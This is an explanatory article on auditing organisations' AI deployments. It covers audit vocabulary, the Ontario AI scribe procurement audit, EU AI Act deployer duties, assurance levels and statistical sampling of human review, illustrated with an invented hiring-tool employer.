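# Auditing AI deployments beyond model performance: scope, evidence and residual risk

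## What an audit of an AI deployment examines

An audit of an AI deployment is an independent, documented examination of how an organisation uses an AI system. The auditor compares evidence with stated criteria and reaches a conclusion. The deployment consists of the system in use, the people who operate and oversee it, their procedures, the data they feed it, its suppliers and the people its output affects. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. A vendor is an outside company that supplies the model, the product built on it or a supporting service.

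*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) traces internal audit as a discipline to the 1930s and describes it as standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. Outside assessments of AI have mostly been narrower. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reviewed third-party assessments of the most capable systems as of December 2025 and found that assessors concentrated on technical systems, often on models alone, and seldom examined how the organisation behind them worked.

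ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) sets out the basic vocabulary, which comes from general auditing practice. Criteria are the requirements an auditor checks the deployment against. Many come from obligations, which are the duties an organisation owes to others under law, contract or its own public commitments, but internal policies and industry standards can also serve as criteria. Evidence consists of records, statements of fact and other information that is relevant to the criteria and that someone else could verify. A finding is the result of comparing the evidence with the criteria. In ISO's usage, a finding can record that a requirement was met, while the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Glossary Comparison* (2024) uses the word only for a shortfall against the criteria. The conclusion is the auditor's judgement on all the findings.

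A control is any measure meant to prevent, detect or correct a harm, such as a human review or an approval step. Assurance is the justified confidence that an audit gives to people who cannot check for themselves, and its level depends on how much the auditor examined.

### A model evaluation and an audit of the same products

A model evaluation tests a model's outputs, for example by measuring its error rate, and is one input to an audit. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), an audit by the Auditor General of Ontario, includes an evaluation of AI scribes, which record a conversation between doctor and patient and draft the medical note. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals judged the resulting notes. Of the 20 systems the agency later approved, 9 fabricated information,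 such as blood tests that nobody in the recording had mentioned, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

That was a revealing evaluation, although two recordings are far too few to estimate an error rate in ordinary practice. The auditors also used its results to examine how systems that did so badly had won approval. Much of the answer was in the scoring sheet, which gave 20 of 530 points (about 4%) to the accuracy of the notes and 159 (30%) to a business presence in Ontario. Bidders needed 371 points overall, with no minimum on any single criterion at that stage, so a bidder with no points for accuracy, security or bias controls could still have scored 407.

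The auditors also found that vendors had generated their notes offline, out of the evaluators' sight, and that 11 of the 20 had submitted no outside audit report or security certification. They then examined what happened after purchase and found that official guidance told doctors to review each note, but doctors did not have to confirm in the software that they had done so. When reporters asked the responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, about the audit, he replied that humans are still part of the equation, according to CP24 (2026). Plenty of doctors may read every note, but without a sign-off or some other record, the province cannot readily show that they do.

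The case also illustrates the terms criterion, evidence, finding and conclusion. One criterion was that controls should address the risks of using third-party vendors. The bids, the scoring rules and the evaluators' comments were evidence, and the missing minimum scores were a finding. The conclusion, addressed to the Speaker of the legislature, was that the responsible ministry lacked consistently effective processes and that the purchasing and health agencies had not evaluated the scribes comprehensively. More testing of the scribes would not have exposed the scoring rule. However, the Auditor General of Ontario did not measure how many errors doctors caught, so readers cannot infer from the audit how many patients were harmed.

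### An invented employer

The same questions arise in hiring. In an invented example, an employer receives 50,000 job applications a year. A screening tool bought from a vendor recommends rejecting 30,000 of them and passes the other 20,000 to the next stage. Recruiters must review every recommended rejection before it takes effect, which means 120 reviews a day over 250 working days. The vendor can update the tool while the employer is using it.

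The arrangement is realistic. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has looked at how employers automate recruitment. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, employers use these tools mainly for early-career roles and roles that attract many applicants, and some may wrongly believe that a tool only supports their decisions when in practice it makes them. The ICO saw a tension between efficiency and meaningful human involvement, most clearly where employers were rejecting people. It studied employers' processes but did not follow what happened to candidates. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026) notes that the evidence came from just over 30 employers who volunteered to talk. The findings are good evidence that the problem exists, but they only weakly indicate how common it is.

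### Three layers

Gomez and colleagues divide what an AI audit examines into model, system and governance layers. They write about frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, but the division also applies to deployers with some adjustment.

At the model layer, auditors test behaviour directly. For the invented employer, they run applications with known right answers through the tool and count the wrong rejections. No other layer gives such direct evidence of how often the tool errs, but these tests don't show whether a recruiter would catch the error. The findings also go out of date fast. Frontier models change, and people keep finding new ways around their safeguards. Findings about a screening tool are more likely to become outdated because the vendor ships an update or the employer starts hiring for different jobs.

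The system layer covers whatever surrounds the model and should detect or contain its failures, including access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response. The recruiters' review belongs here. The great advantage of this layer is that auditors can watch controls under live conditions. They can establish whether someone would notice a failure, but not how many failures there are or whether the organisation should have deployed the system. Gomez and colleagues rate these findings' speed of decay as medium, because logging and access rules change more slowly than models.

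Governance covers who may approve a system, who must hear about problems and who can stop it. Auditors work mostly from interviews, documents and walk-throughs of procedures, so this layer is the least expensive to audit, and its findings stay valid longest because decision rights seldom change. However, an organization can have tidy paperwork and still fail technically. The paper's example is the credit-reporting company Equifax, whose documented risk registers and incident policies could have reassured an auditor who looked no further. The company had left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them in the 2017 breach.

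These ratings of high, medium and low decay are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and are best read as an ordering. The ordering is still useful for scheduling checks. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the timing of checks to the pace of change, with periodic deep assessment for governance, a fresh review after events such as releases and incidents, and automated monitoring for behaviour that can shift from day to day. Under that approach, the employer's auditor should re-examine the tool's error rate after a vendor update, and probably the recruiters as well, since they now face different mistakes. The auditor need not revisit who has authority to approve the tool.

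### Why one component tested alone can mislead

An auditor can assess one part of an organisation correctly and still be wrong about the organisation as a whole. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about the whole from a partial or simplified unit of analysis, and they describe four ways it happens. Their paper does not cover companies that only deploy other people's systems, but its reasoning depends on how parts interact, so it also applies to the invented employer.

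*Portfolio blindness* means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and treating it as typical. The employer might show the auditor the version that screens graduates while an older version screens warehouse staff. *Configuration drift* means that settings change while the model stays the same. If someone raises the cut-off score, the tool might recommend 35,000 rejections instead of 30,000, and an evaluation of the model would not detect the difference. *Boundary mismatch* is a security problem in which one boundary is strong but a more important one is weak. The vendor might protect applicants' data well inside the tool while recruiters export it to a shared folder that anyone in the company can open.

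The remaining form, safe components in an unsafe assembly, is the most important for a deployment with human review. Suppose tool A wrongly recommends rejecting 1,500 qualified applicants a year and tool B wrongly recommends rejecting 3,000. A would do better in a model evaluation. But if recruiters trust A and reverse only one in ten of its wrong recommendations, while they are wary of B and reverse seven in ten, the employer wrongly rejects 1,350 people with A and 900 with B. Recruiters' actual behaviour would have to be measured, but testing the tools alone could not show which arrangement does less harm.

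No auditor can examine everything, and testing one component is cheaper and easier to repeat than studying an organisation. Brundage and colleagues largely accept this objection to broader audits. They allow an audit to concentrate on one component, provided that the auditor relates the conclusion to the wider organisation and lists the assumptions under which that component is representative.

They also say that nobody should fully trust an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model unless auditors have examined that model too. This condition is stricter and harder to accept in full. They acknowledge that frontier auditing, as they define it, does not yet exist, so every deployer that builds on such a model would fall short. An employer's auditor can still measure how often the tool errs on that employer's job applications, which is a large part of what anyone needs to know for a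 hiring decision. The condition is more convincing for risks that local testing would miss, such as a security flaw in the underlying model.

### Who audits, and who relies on the result

ISO classifies audits by the auditor's relation to the organisation. First-party audits are internal. Customers or other interested parties conduct second-party audits, and independent bodies conduct third-party audits. A slightly finer division of the work helps when auditing AI deployments.

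| Type | Who does the work | Who mainly relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The organisation's own auditors, or a firm it hires for that role | The board and senior management |
| External audit | An independent firm, or a customer examining its supplier | Customers, investors, insurers |
| Certification | A body that checks conformity with a published standard | Buyers choosing between suppliers |
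| Regulatory inspection | A public authority that enforces a particular law | The public, and the people whom that law protects |
| Public audit | An audit office independent of the government it examines | The legislature and taxpayers |

Internal auditors usually see the most. They report to the board, and their role is meant to give them unrestricted access to internal information. Outsiders may still feel that the organisation is auditing itself. Hiring an external firm partly addresses that concern but raises another, because the organisation under audit often pays the firm. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

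Certification is useful when the standard covers the buyer's concern, but buyers do not always check that it does. In Ontario, evaluators confirmed that vendors' SOC 2 reports, in which an outside auditor describes a vendor's security and data controls, had arrived on time, and checked whether the reports noted exceptions. They did not check whether the controls addressed AI risks.

A regulator's inspection is limited to the law it enforces. In 2024 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office published the results of audits of companies that develop and provide AI recruitment tools. Inside Global Tech's *ICO Audit on AI Recruitment Tools* (2024) reports that the companies agreed to take part and that the auditors assessed compliance with data protection law, excluding generative AI and tools that process biometric data. An employer could learn something about how its vendor handles personal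 data from a good result in such an audit, but nothing about the employer's own recruiters.

### Risk before and after controls

Someone eventually has to judge how much risk is left, whoever carries out the audit. Five terms are used in making that judgment, and the IIA's glossary has entries for all of them except risk acceptance. The figures below are again for tool B.

Inherent risk is the risk that would exist without any controls. For tool B, it is the risk that the employer would turn away all 3,000 qualified applicants whom the tool wrongly recommends rejecting.

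Residual risk is the risk that remains after controls are applied, given how well they work in practice. If recruiters reverse 2,100 of the 3,000 wrong recommendations, 900 wrong rejections remain, however strict the written procedure is.

Risk appetite is the kinds and amount of risk an organisation is willing to take to pursue its aims. The employer's board might accept some wrong rejections to hire faster, but none that result from unlawful discrimination.

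Risk tolerance is the limit an organisation sets for a particular risk, beyond which someone must act or escalate. If the employer's limit were 600 wrong rejections a year, the head of recruitment would have to act on the 900.

Risk acceptance is a recorded decision by an authorised person to carry a residual risk. A director might accept in writing the residual risk for the 900 while the employer retrains its recruiters. An auditor would then test whether the director had the authority and the evidence to accept it.

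## Setting the scope and the criteria

Before gathering most of the evidence, an auditor decides what to examine (the scope) and which criteria to apply. The auditor first finds the AI systems in use, then draws the boundary of the deployment, lists the obligations that apply inside it, ranks the risks, and finally chooses how deeply and how often to check. Early mistakes do the most harm, because a system missed in the first step won't be tested.

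### Finding the systems in use

An AI inventory lists every AI system an organisation uses, with its owner, purpose, vendor, version and the people its output affects. Management's own list tends to include products bought as AI. It is more likely to miss chatbots that staff use without approval and features that vendors add to existing software through routine updates, which leave no new purchase record. So the auditor also checks invoices, vendors' release notes, sign-in logs and expense claims, and interviews the people who do the work. Staff are more likely to admit unapproved use if management has promised not to punish them for it.

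Suppose the invented employer's management lists only the screening tool in its inventory. Release notes show that the applicant database has since gained a feature that ranks candidates. In interviews, some recruiters say they paste applications into a public chatbot and read its summary before they review a rejection. If those recruiters handle three in ten reviews, the chatbot influences 9,000 of the 30,000 reviews a year but is missing from the inventory.

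The auditor can also check the inventory by picking 50 rejected applicants at random, tracing all the software that handled each application and comparing it with the list. Any system missing from the list shows that the inventory is incomplete. Finding none is only weak evidence that it is complete, because a system that handles 1% of applications has about a 60% chance of not appearing in a sample of 50. The interviews are still necessary because a chatbot used in a browser window may leave no trace in the application record.

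### Drawing the boundary

Auditors can set the boundary by following one application from the online form to its outcome, including any complaint. At the invented employer, the scope would cover the form, the tool and its cut-off score, the recruiters and their instructions, the vendor's updates and the complaints process. It should also include the 20,000 applications that the tool passes, because auditors can't compare selection rates between groups of applicants from rejections alone.

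Some exclusions from an audit's scope are sensible, such as a payroll system that another auditor has already covered. Exclusions that the audited organisation chose deserve more suspicion. Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on non-public information. They want auditors to set their own metrics and criteria, rather than only validate the company's.

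An employer can shape an audit in the same way without any obvious bad faith. Suppose its HR department, to protect staff privacy, asks the auditor to leave out individual recruiters' decisions. The audit would then omit the only control that could stop a wrong recommendation from becoming a wrong rejection. Replacing recruiters' names with codes would address most of the privacy concern. If HR still refuses, the auditor should either decline the work or limit the conclusion to the tool, and record who asked for the exclusion, the reason given and what the auditor can no longer conclude.

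### The register of obligations

A register of obligations lists each duty with its source, the person it is owed to, the control meant to fulfil it and the evidence that would show the control working. Auditors also enter internal policies, which supply criteria but are not obligations. The four rows below are for the invented employer, which we assume recruits in the European Union, and only the legal duty in them is real.

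| Source | Duty | Person owed | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law: EU AI Act, Article 26(2), from 2 December 2027 | Assign oversight of the tool to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Applicants | Only trained recruiters review, and they can overturn any recommendation | Training records, system permissions, a sample of overturned recommendations |
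| Contract with the vendor | Use the tool only for the types of job the vendor has tested it on | The vendor | Settings block the tool for other vacancies | Exported settings compared with the year's vacancies |
| Internal policy | Review every recommended rejection before it takes effect | The board, which approved the policy | The software holds each rejection until a recruiter signs it off | Sign-offs and their times, matched to recommendations |
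| Public promise on the careers page | Give any rejected applicant a second human review within ten working days of a request | Applicants | A named manager tracks requests against the deadline | Request log, replies and their dates |

The auditor reads each row of the register from duty to control to evidence. A duty with no control is already a finding, and if a control has no evidence, the organisation cannot show that it works, as happened with the unrecorded review of doctors' notes in Ontario. Where evidence exists, the register often reduces a broad duty to a simple count. If the hypothetical employer's log held 28,800 sign-offs for 30,000 recommended rejections, 1,200 people would have had no recorded review.

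### Deployers' duties under the EU AI Act

The legal row needs exact wording because the European Union changed the dates in July 2026. Many of the most demanding rules in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, concern systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including filtering job applications. Other systems count as high-risk because they are part of regulated products, such as medical devices.

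The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products. The Council of the EU calls the Annex III systems "stand-alone" in its *Artificial intelligence act* timeline. The rules were originally due to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

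The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the full text of the deployer's duties. A deployer of a high-risk system must:

- use the system in accordance with the provider's instructions (the provider is usually the vendor);
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose;
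- monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities if there is reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk;
- report serious incidents immediately;
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise;
- tell workers' representatives and affected workers before using the system at the workplace;
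- tell people when an Annex III system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them;
- cooperate with the authorities.

The six-month rule sets only a minimum period for keeping logs, so by the time of a yearly audit, the invented employer could lawfully have deleted those for about 15,000 of the year's 30,000 recommendations. When setting the scope, the auditor should ask for logs to be kept longer, as far as data protection law permits.

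The high-risk rules also exempt systems already on the market or in service before the starting date, unless they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Orrick's summary describes the test as whether someone has "substantially modified" the system, which is close to a term the Act uses elsewhere for a different purpose. It also dates the deadline for a Commission act to August 2028, while the Official Journal text says August 2027. Such summaries are useful for finding a rule, but a register should copy the official wording. The invented employer's vendor can update its tool at any time, so after December 2027 someone will have to decide whether each update counts as a significant design change.

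The AI literacy duty already applies. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* dates the duty from February 2025 and its enforcement from August 2026. As amended, it requires deployers to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. An auditor can therefore check today whether the employer trains its recruiters. Before December 2027, the auditor can use Article 26 to judge how ready the employer is, but should not report a shortfall against it as a breach.

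Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), another law firm's copy of the amended Act, also helps identify which duties fall outside the register. The Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems, so an ordinary private employer doesn't need one for a hiring tool.

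The inventory also matters because, under Article 25 of the same text, a deployer that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations, including risk management under Article 9. Recruiters who use a public chatbot to rank applicants might put their employer in that position. The chatbot's original provider would normally have to cooperate and hand over documentation, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

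### Criteria that a deployment can fail

If an auditor copies phrases such as "necessary competence" and "sufficiently representative" into the criteria unchanged, almost any evidence will satisfy them. "Recruiters exercise meaningful oversight" is also too vague, because the employer can always offer a training slide as evidence. The employer can fail a criterion such as "No more than 600 wrong rejections a year remain after review", and would fail it with tool B, which leaves 900.

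*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), from the AI auditing company Eticas, uses a real example to show how to turn a vague requirement into a graded result. The example uses published benchmark results for an older version of GPT-4, in which testers put email addresses into the model's input and counted how often its output revealed them. The rate was 0% when the prompt contained no example of such a disclosure, 51% with one example and 84% with three. Eticas grades on the worst result and puts rates of 60% or more in its most severe band, so the model received an E, the bottom grade.

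If the only criterion had been "the system protects personal data", a company could have cited the 0% result. Averaging the results to 45% would have hidden how quickly the protection failed. Galdon Clavell and her co-authors describe their thresholds as a first-pass calibration, and another auditor might reasonably choose different ones. In either case, the auditor has to set the thresholds before seeing the results.

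### Ranking the risks

Few auditors can test every duty in the register equally well. Gomez and colleagues describe risk-based planning, in which the board approves an audit plan based on the organisation's main risks rather than a rotation through departments. To rank risks, an auditor can ask how many people a failure would affect, how badly, whether anyone could correct it, and how little the organisation knows about its own controls. At the invented employer, wrong rejections that recruiters miss would rank first because they could affect many people, most of whom would never find out. Unapproved chatbot use would also rank high, since it exposes applicants' personal data.

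A published risk list helps the auditor notice what a ranking has left out. The Eticas taxonomy has 10 categories, divided into 21 sub-groups and 70 subcategories, and the researchers estimate that a comprehensive assessment covers roughly 10 to 30 of the subcategories. They define each subcategory so that a single method can test it, and split any risk that needs two, which makes the list fairly easy to turn into a work plan. The entry on unequal outcomes for protected groups, for instance, includes barriers for disabled people and disadvantages that affect only people with a particular combination of characteristics. An auditor who had planned only to compare men with women would see from this entry that the plan was too narrow.

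The list can also lead an auditor to exclude important risks. For a résumé-screening tool, Galdon Clavell and colleagues name four categories: bias and fairness, privacy and confidentiality, governance, and transparency and explainability. They omit reliability, their category for incorrect or inconsistent output. They offer the example to illustrate coarse scoping, not as a complete plan, but an auditor who followed it literally would miss the invented employer's largest risk.

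Another gap is harder for an outsider to see because Eticas publishes only the 8 categories and 32 subcategories that it considers established. The two unpublished categories cover organisational readiness and the relationship between people and AI, including overreliance and the loss of meaningful human control. Those risks apply directly to a deployment in which recruiters review 120 recommended rejections a day. Brundage and colleagues also leave the gradual loss of human skills outside the focus of their framework. An employer's auditor therefore has to add these risks to the scope.

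The taxonomy grew out of audits of more than 50 systems in 12 sectors, and the researchers say that its shape reflects the work they happened to do. When they know of a way that a risk can arise but have no test for it, they leave an empty slot in the entry. A scope document can do the same, so that readers don't mistake an untested risk for an absent one.

### Choosing the depth

Auditors in other industries commonly distinguish limited from reasonable assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier developers. The readiness dates below are their estimates from January 2026.

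| Level | Typical access | Reliance on the company's word | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Heavy; auditors take formal statements largely at face value | Already achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate: months at least | Some view of the system's internals, samples of logs, incident history, interviews across departments | Moderate; auditors rely mainly on direct evidence but assume that samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 |
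| AAL-3, high: several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any process or decision | Low; auditors verify every material point but assume that their monitoring works | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment |
| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Minimal; auditors design the checks to expose deliberate deception | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment |

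Only AAL-1 was in use when they wrote, and they noted that some other fields would not count work at that level as an audit. They called AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. Their rough cost estimates, which they described as highly uncertain, were $300,000–$600,000 for AAL-1, about $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

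Much of this doesn't apply to an ordinary deployer. An employer has no secret training runs to detect and usually holds no copy of the model, and the cost estimates don't transfer either. The progression from accepting statements to checking them is still useful. At AAL-1, auditors can notice that a policy and its supporting documents disagree, but not that staff ignore both, which is too limited for a deployment that depends on human review. At AAL-2, auditors also interview people about how they make decisions in practice, repeat a sample of the company's own tests, and confirm that the audited system is the one in use. The employer's auditor can do all of this for the recruiters and the tool's settings, because the people and records are in-house.

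The auditor may have much less access to the vendor's model. They might have AAL-2 evidence about the recruiters but little more than the vendor's statements about how it built the tool. It makes sense to state the audit's depth for each part of the deployment, because a conclusion that depends on both parts can be no firmer than the evidence for the weaker one. Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 are also better able to catch mistakes than fraud. An ordinary deployment audit has the same limit, and its scope document should say that it assumes nobody is deliberately misleading the auditor.

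### Choosing the timing

Gomez and colleagues distinguish how often an organisation updates its audit plan from how often auditors return to a particular area. Internal audit standards require the risk assessment behind the plan to be redone at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends a quarterly review. Auditors commonly examine high-risk areas about once a year, moderate-risk areas every 12 to 24 months and low-risk areas every 24 to 36 months.

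Annual audits are predictable and manageable for staff, but they work poorly for a tool that changes between audits. If the hypothetical employer's vendor released a major update one month after the audit, the new version would recommend about 27,500 rejections before the next audit.

An event-triggered audit starts when something changes or goes wrong. The employer might choose vendor updates, a new cut-off score, a new type of vacancy or a cluster of complaints as triggers. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a rapid review takes six to eight weeks and note that it gives only limited assurance. In that time the tool would recommend another 3,500 to 4,600 rejections, so if the trigger is a vendor update, the employer may want to delay it until the review is finished. The method also depends on someone noticing the event and telling the auditor.

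Continuous auditing uses software to check controls and data all the time. If someone raised the employer's cut-off score and recommended rejections went from about 120 a day to 140, a simple automated count would show the change within days. The same count would miss an update that changed who was recommended for rejection but left the daily total at about 120. Continuous auditing also costs a lot to set up, and someone has to audit the monitoring software too.

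The employer can combine all three, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, and keep the annual audit for the register and decision rights. More frequent full audits would take recruiters away from the reviews the audit is meant to protect. Brundage and colleagues add that findings should state explicit conditions and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. The employer's auditor could tie the error-rate finding to a named version of the tool, a cut-off score and a list of job types, so the head of recruitment would know on the day of an update that the finding had expired.

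## Gathering evidence and deciding how much is enough

Once the criteria are set, the auditor has to find out whether the deployment meets them. Evidence deserves more weight when it is hard to fake and hard to misread. A manager can write a policy in an afternoon, whether or not the control it describes works, but would struggle to invent a year of consistent system records.

### Ranking the evidence

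Financial auditors have the most developed rules on evidence. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of listed companies. These standards don't bind auditors of AI deployments, but most of the reasoning transfers. *AS 2201*, the PCAOB's standard for auditing the controls behind financial reports, ranks four tests by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are inquiry (asking people), observation (watching them work), inspection of documents, and re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control independently. Inquiry alone is not enough to conclude that a control works.

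A deployment audit needs a slightly longer list of evidence types. It helps to separate policies, which describe what should happen, from records that people and systems create as they work, and to add direct tests, in which the auditor already knows the right answer. The table lists the evidence roughly in order from easiest to hardest to fake.

| Evidence | Example at the invented employer | How it can mislead |
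|---|---|---|
| Policies and similar documents | The rule that recruiters review every recommended rejection | Someone can write a rule without changing anyone's work |
| Interviews | Recruiters describe how they review an application | People may repeat their training or describe a good day |
| Observation | The auditor sits beside a recruiter for a morning | Recruiters may take more care while someone is watching |
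| System logs | The times at which recruiters opened and signed off each application | Administrators may be able to edit entries, and an open window doesn't prove that anyone read it |
| Re-performance | A second recruiter reviews the same applications without seeing the first decisions | Both recruiters may share a blind spot |
| Direct tests | The auditor submits applications with known right outcomes | The test cases may be easier than real ones |

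This ranking places policies lower than the PCAOB places inspection because the PCAOB is referring to documents that record a control at work, such as a signed authorisation. Direct tests can also cover people. For example, a seeded-error test mixes known wrong recommendations with real ones and counts how many of the wrong ones reviewers catch.

The reliability of evidence also depends on its source. Under the PCAOB's audit evidence standard, *AS 1105*, information from a knowledgeable outsider is generally more reliable than information from inside the company, and evidence that auditors obtain themselves is more reliable than evidence they receive indirectly. Auditors can't make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same type. For example, if twelve recruiters repeat the same training slide, the auditor mostly learns what was on the slide.

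Weak evidence is worth collecting because it can reveal a problem even when it can't rule one out. The auditor learned from interviews that some of the invented employer's recruiters were using a public chatbot. A recruiter who admits to skipping reviews is more believable than one who denies it, because the admission is embarrassing.

### Turning documents into tests

Gomez and colleagues sort the information an auditor might need into four classes. Structural information covers how an organisation intends to govern itself, and procedural information covers the steps meant to put those intentions into practice. Operational information, such as interviews and incident records, concerns what people do. Technical information comes from the systems and includes logs, settings and test results.

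The classes describe what the evidence is about and roughly how sensitive it is. They don't rank its strength, since an interview and an incident record are both operational. They are mainly useful for planning, because an auditor who has collected only structural and procedural information knows what the organisation intended but very little about what happened. The researchers pair examples from each class with a test, and most of these tests have a close equivalent for a deployer.

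| Class | Evidence and test for a frontier developer | Equivalent for the invented employer |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Board minutes: did any deployment go ahead despite recorded, unresolved safety concerns? | Minutes approving the screening tool: did anyone object, and what happened next? |
| Procedural | Privacy assessments: did the company handle requests to erase personal data on time? | The promise of a second human review: did applicants get one within ten working days? |
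| Operational | Incident reports: did each incident lead to a suitable response, such as a stronger control? | Complaints: did any of them change the cut-off score or the recruiters' instructions? |
| Technical | Model files: is the model in use identical to the one that passed the safety tests? | Version and settings: do they match the ones that the auditor tested? |

Auditors can test whether a document affects what a company does by looking for events it should have caused. For a safety framework, one test is to look for decisions that it stopped or substantially changed. If there are none after several years, the framework isn't necessarily useless, because perhaps nothing dangerous came up. But the auditor then has good reason to ask managers for the closest call they remember and to look up what they did.

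### Design tests and operating tests

A control can fail because it is badly designed or because nobody carries it out. In a design test, the auditor assumes that people with the necessary authority and competence follow the control exactly as written, and asks whether it would then prevent or catch the harm. In an operating test, the auditor checks whether people carried out the control over a period, whether it worked, and whether they had the authority and competence to do it properly.

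Auditors often test a control's design with a walkthrough, in which they follow one case from start to finish, using the same screens and documents as the staff and questioning people at each important step. At the invented employer, suppose four recruiters share 120 reviews a day and each sets aside two hours for them. That allows four minutes a review. If a careful review takes ten minutes, the control fails its design test, and the auditor can report this without examining past records.

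Before the 2017 breach that Gomez and colleagues cite, Equifax had written policies but hadn't installed the software updates, or patches, that would have closed known security flaws. An auditor running a design test would have read the policies and checked whether they assigned someone to install each patch, set a deadline and assigned someone to check the work. Policies can pass a design test even when a server is still open to attack, so the auditor also needs evidence that the patches were installed.

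An operating test would have started from the servers. The auditor could have taken a public list of known flaws, scanned every machine for software that contains them, and compared the results with the company's patching records. Sampling only the patches that staff had recorded as complete would have been much less useful, because a patch that nobody installed wouldn't have been in the sample.

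Human review needs the same treatment. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US organisation for public company auditors, warns that a sign-off by itself is little or no evidence that a review was effective. It advises examining the steps the reviewer took to identify and investigate significant differences, and the conclusions they reached. For the invented employer, the most revealing records are those of strong-looking applications that the tool recommended rejecting. The auditor can check whether the recruiter opened the application, what reason they gave and whether that reason fits the candidate's documents.

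### How many records to check

Software can count some failures across a whole year. The 1,200 missing sign-offs in the register example came from comparing two totals, and a sample would have made the count less certain. Sampling is for checks that need human judgement. Someone has to read the application, the recruiter's reason and the times in the log to decide whether a signed-off review took place. In the calculations below, a missed review is one where the record shows no sign that the recruiter examined the application.

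If the criterion is a miss rate below 5%, an auditor who checks 59 randomly chosen records and finds no missed review has 95% confidence that it is met. If the true miss rate were exactly 5%, each record would have a 95% chance of showing a proper review, and the chance of drawing 59 without a miss would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.0485. With 58 records the chance would be 0.051, slightly above the 0.05 limit for 95% confidence. The year's total hardly affects the sample size needed, so 59 records would be enough for 30,000 reviews or 300,000.

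The 95% means that if recruiters really miss 5% of reviews or more, an auditor using this test will wrongly clear them at most one time in twenty. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, has a nearly identical example, in which a sample of 60 with no failures can support a 5% limit and a sample with two or more might not. The standard leaves a single failure to the auditor's judgement. By the same arithmetic, one miss in 60 gives only about 81% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%.

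To allow one miss and keep 95% confidence, the auditor needs 93 records. If the true miss rate is 5%, the chance of finding at most one miss among them is 0.95⁹³ + 93 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹², which is just under 0.05. The bigger sample is also fairer to recruiters who do the job well. If they miss only 1% of reviews, their chance of passing rises from about 55% on the 59-record test to about 76% on the 93-record test.

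The auditor has to choose the sampling plan before looking at the records. Checking 59 records, finding one miss and then adding another 34 gives the control a second chance to pass, which raises the risk of wrongly clearing a control with a 5% miss rate to about 7.5%.

A 5% limit is also looser than it may sound, since it would allow nearly 1,500 missed reviews a year at this employer. To lower the limit to 1%, or 300 people, the auditor would have to check 299 records and find no misses. For some controls, it makes no sense to set a tolerable rate. Attackers may need only one unpatched server, so the auditor of a company like Equifax should scan every server.

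How much evidence is enough also depends on the control. The PCAOB expects more evidence when a control is more likely to fail or when its failure would do more harm. It generally treats automated controls as less risky than those that depend on a person, if the company manages changes to its software properly. If the employer's software blocks every rejection until a recruiter signs it off, a few attempts to get around the block may be enough to show whether it works, but they would not show how carefully recruiters read before signing off.

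It also takes less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works. The cause of each miss affects how much more the auditor needs to check. A recruiter who was called away and forgot one application made a mistake, but a recruiter who signed off 200 applications in a minute falsified the record. In the second case, the auditor would need to check that person's other reviews, and probably whether colleagues do the same.

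### When a clean sample proves little

The calculation assumes that every record had the same chance of selection, which isn't true if the employer picks the 59 records. If 1,500 of the year's reviews were missed and nearly all of them belonged to one overworked team, a manager could supply records from another team and produce a sample with no missed reviews, without forging anything. Under the PCAOB's rules, auditors can't project results from hand-picked items to the whole population, even if they picked the items themselves. Auditors may still want to examine every review that took under ten seconds, but should report that result separately.

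Advance notice causes a similar problem. If the auditor sends a list of 59 application numbers and waits two weeks for the files, staff have time to fill in missing reasons. It is safer to copy the full set of records first and draw the sample from the copy.

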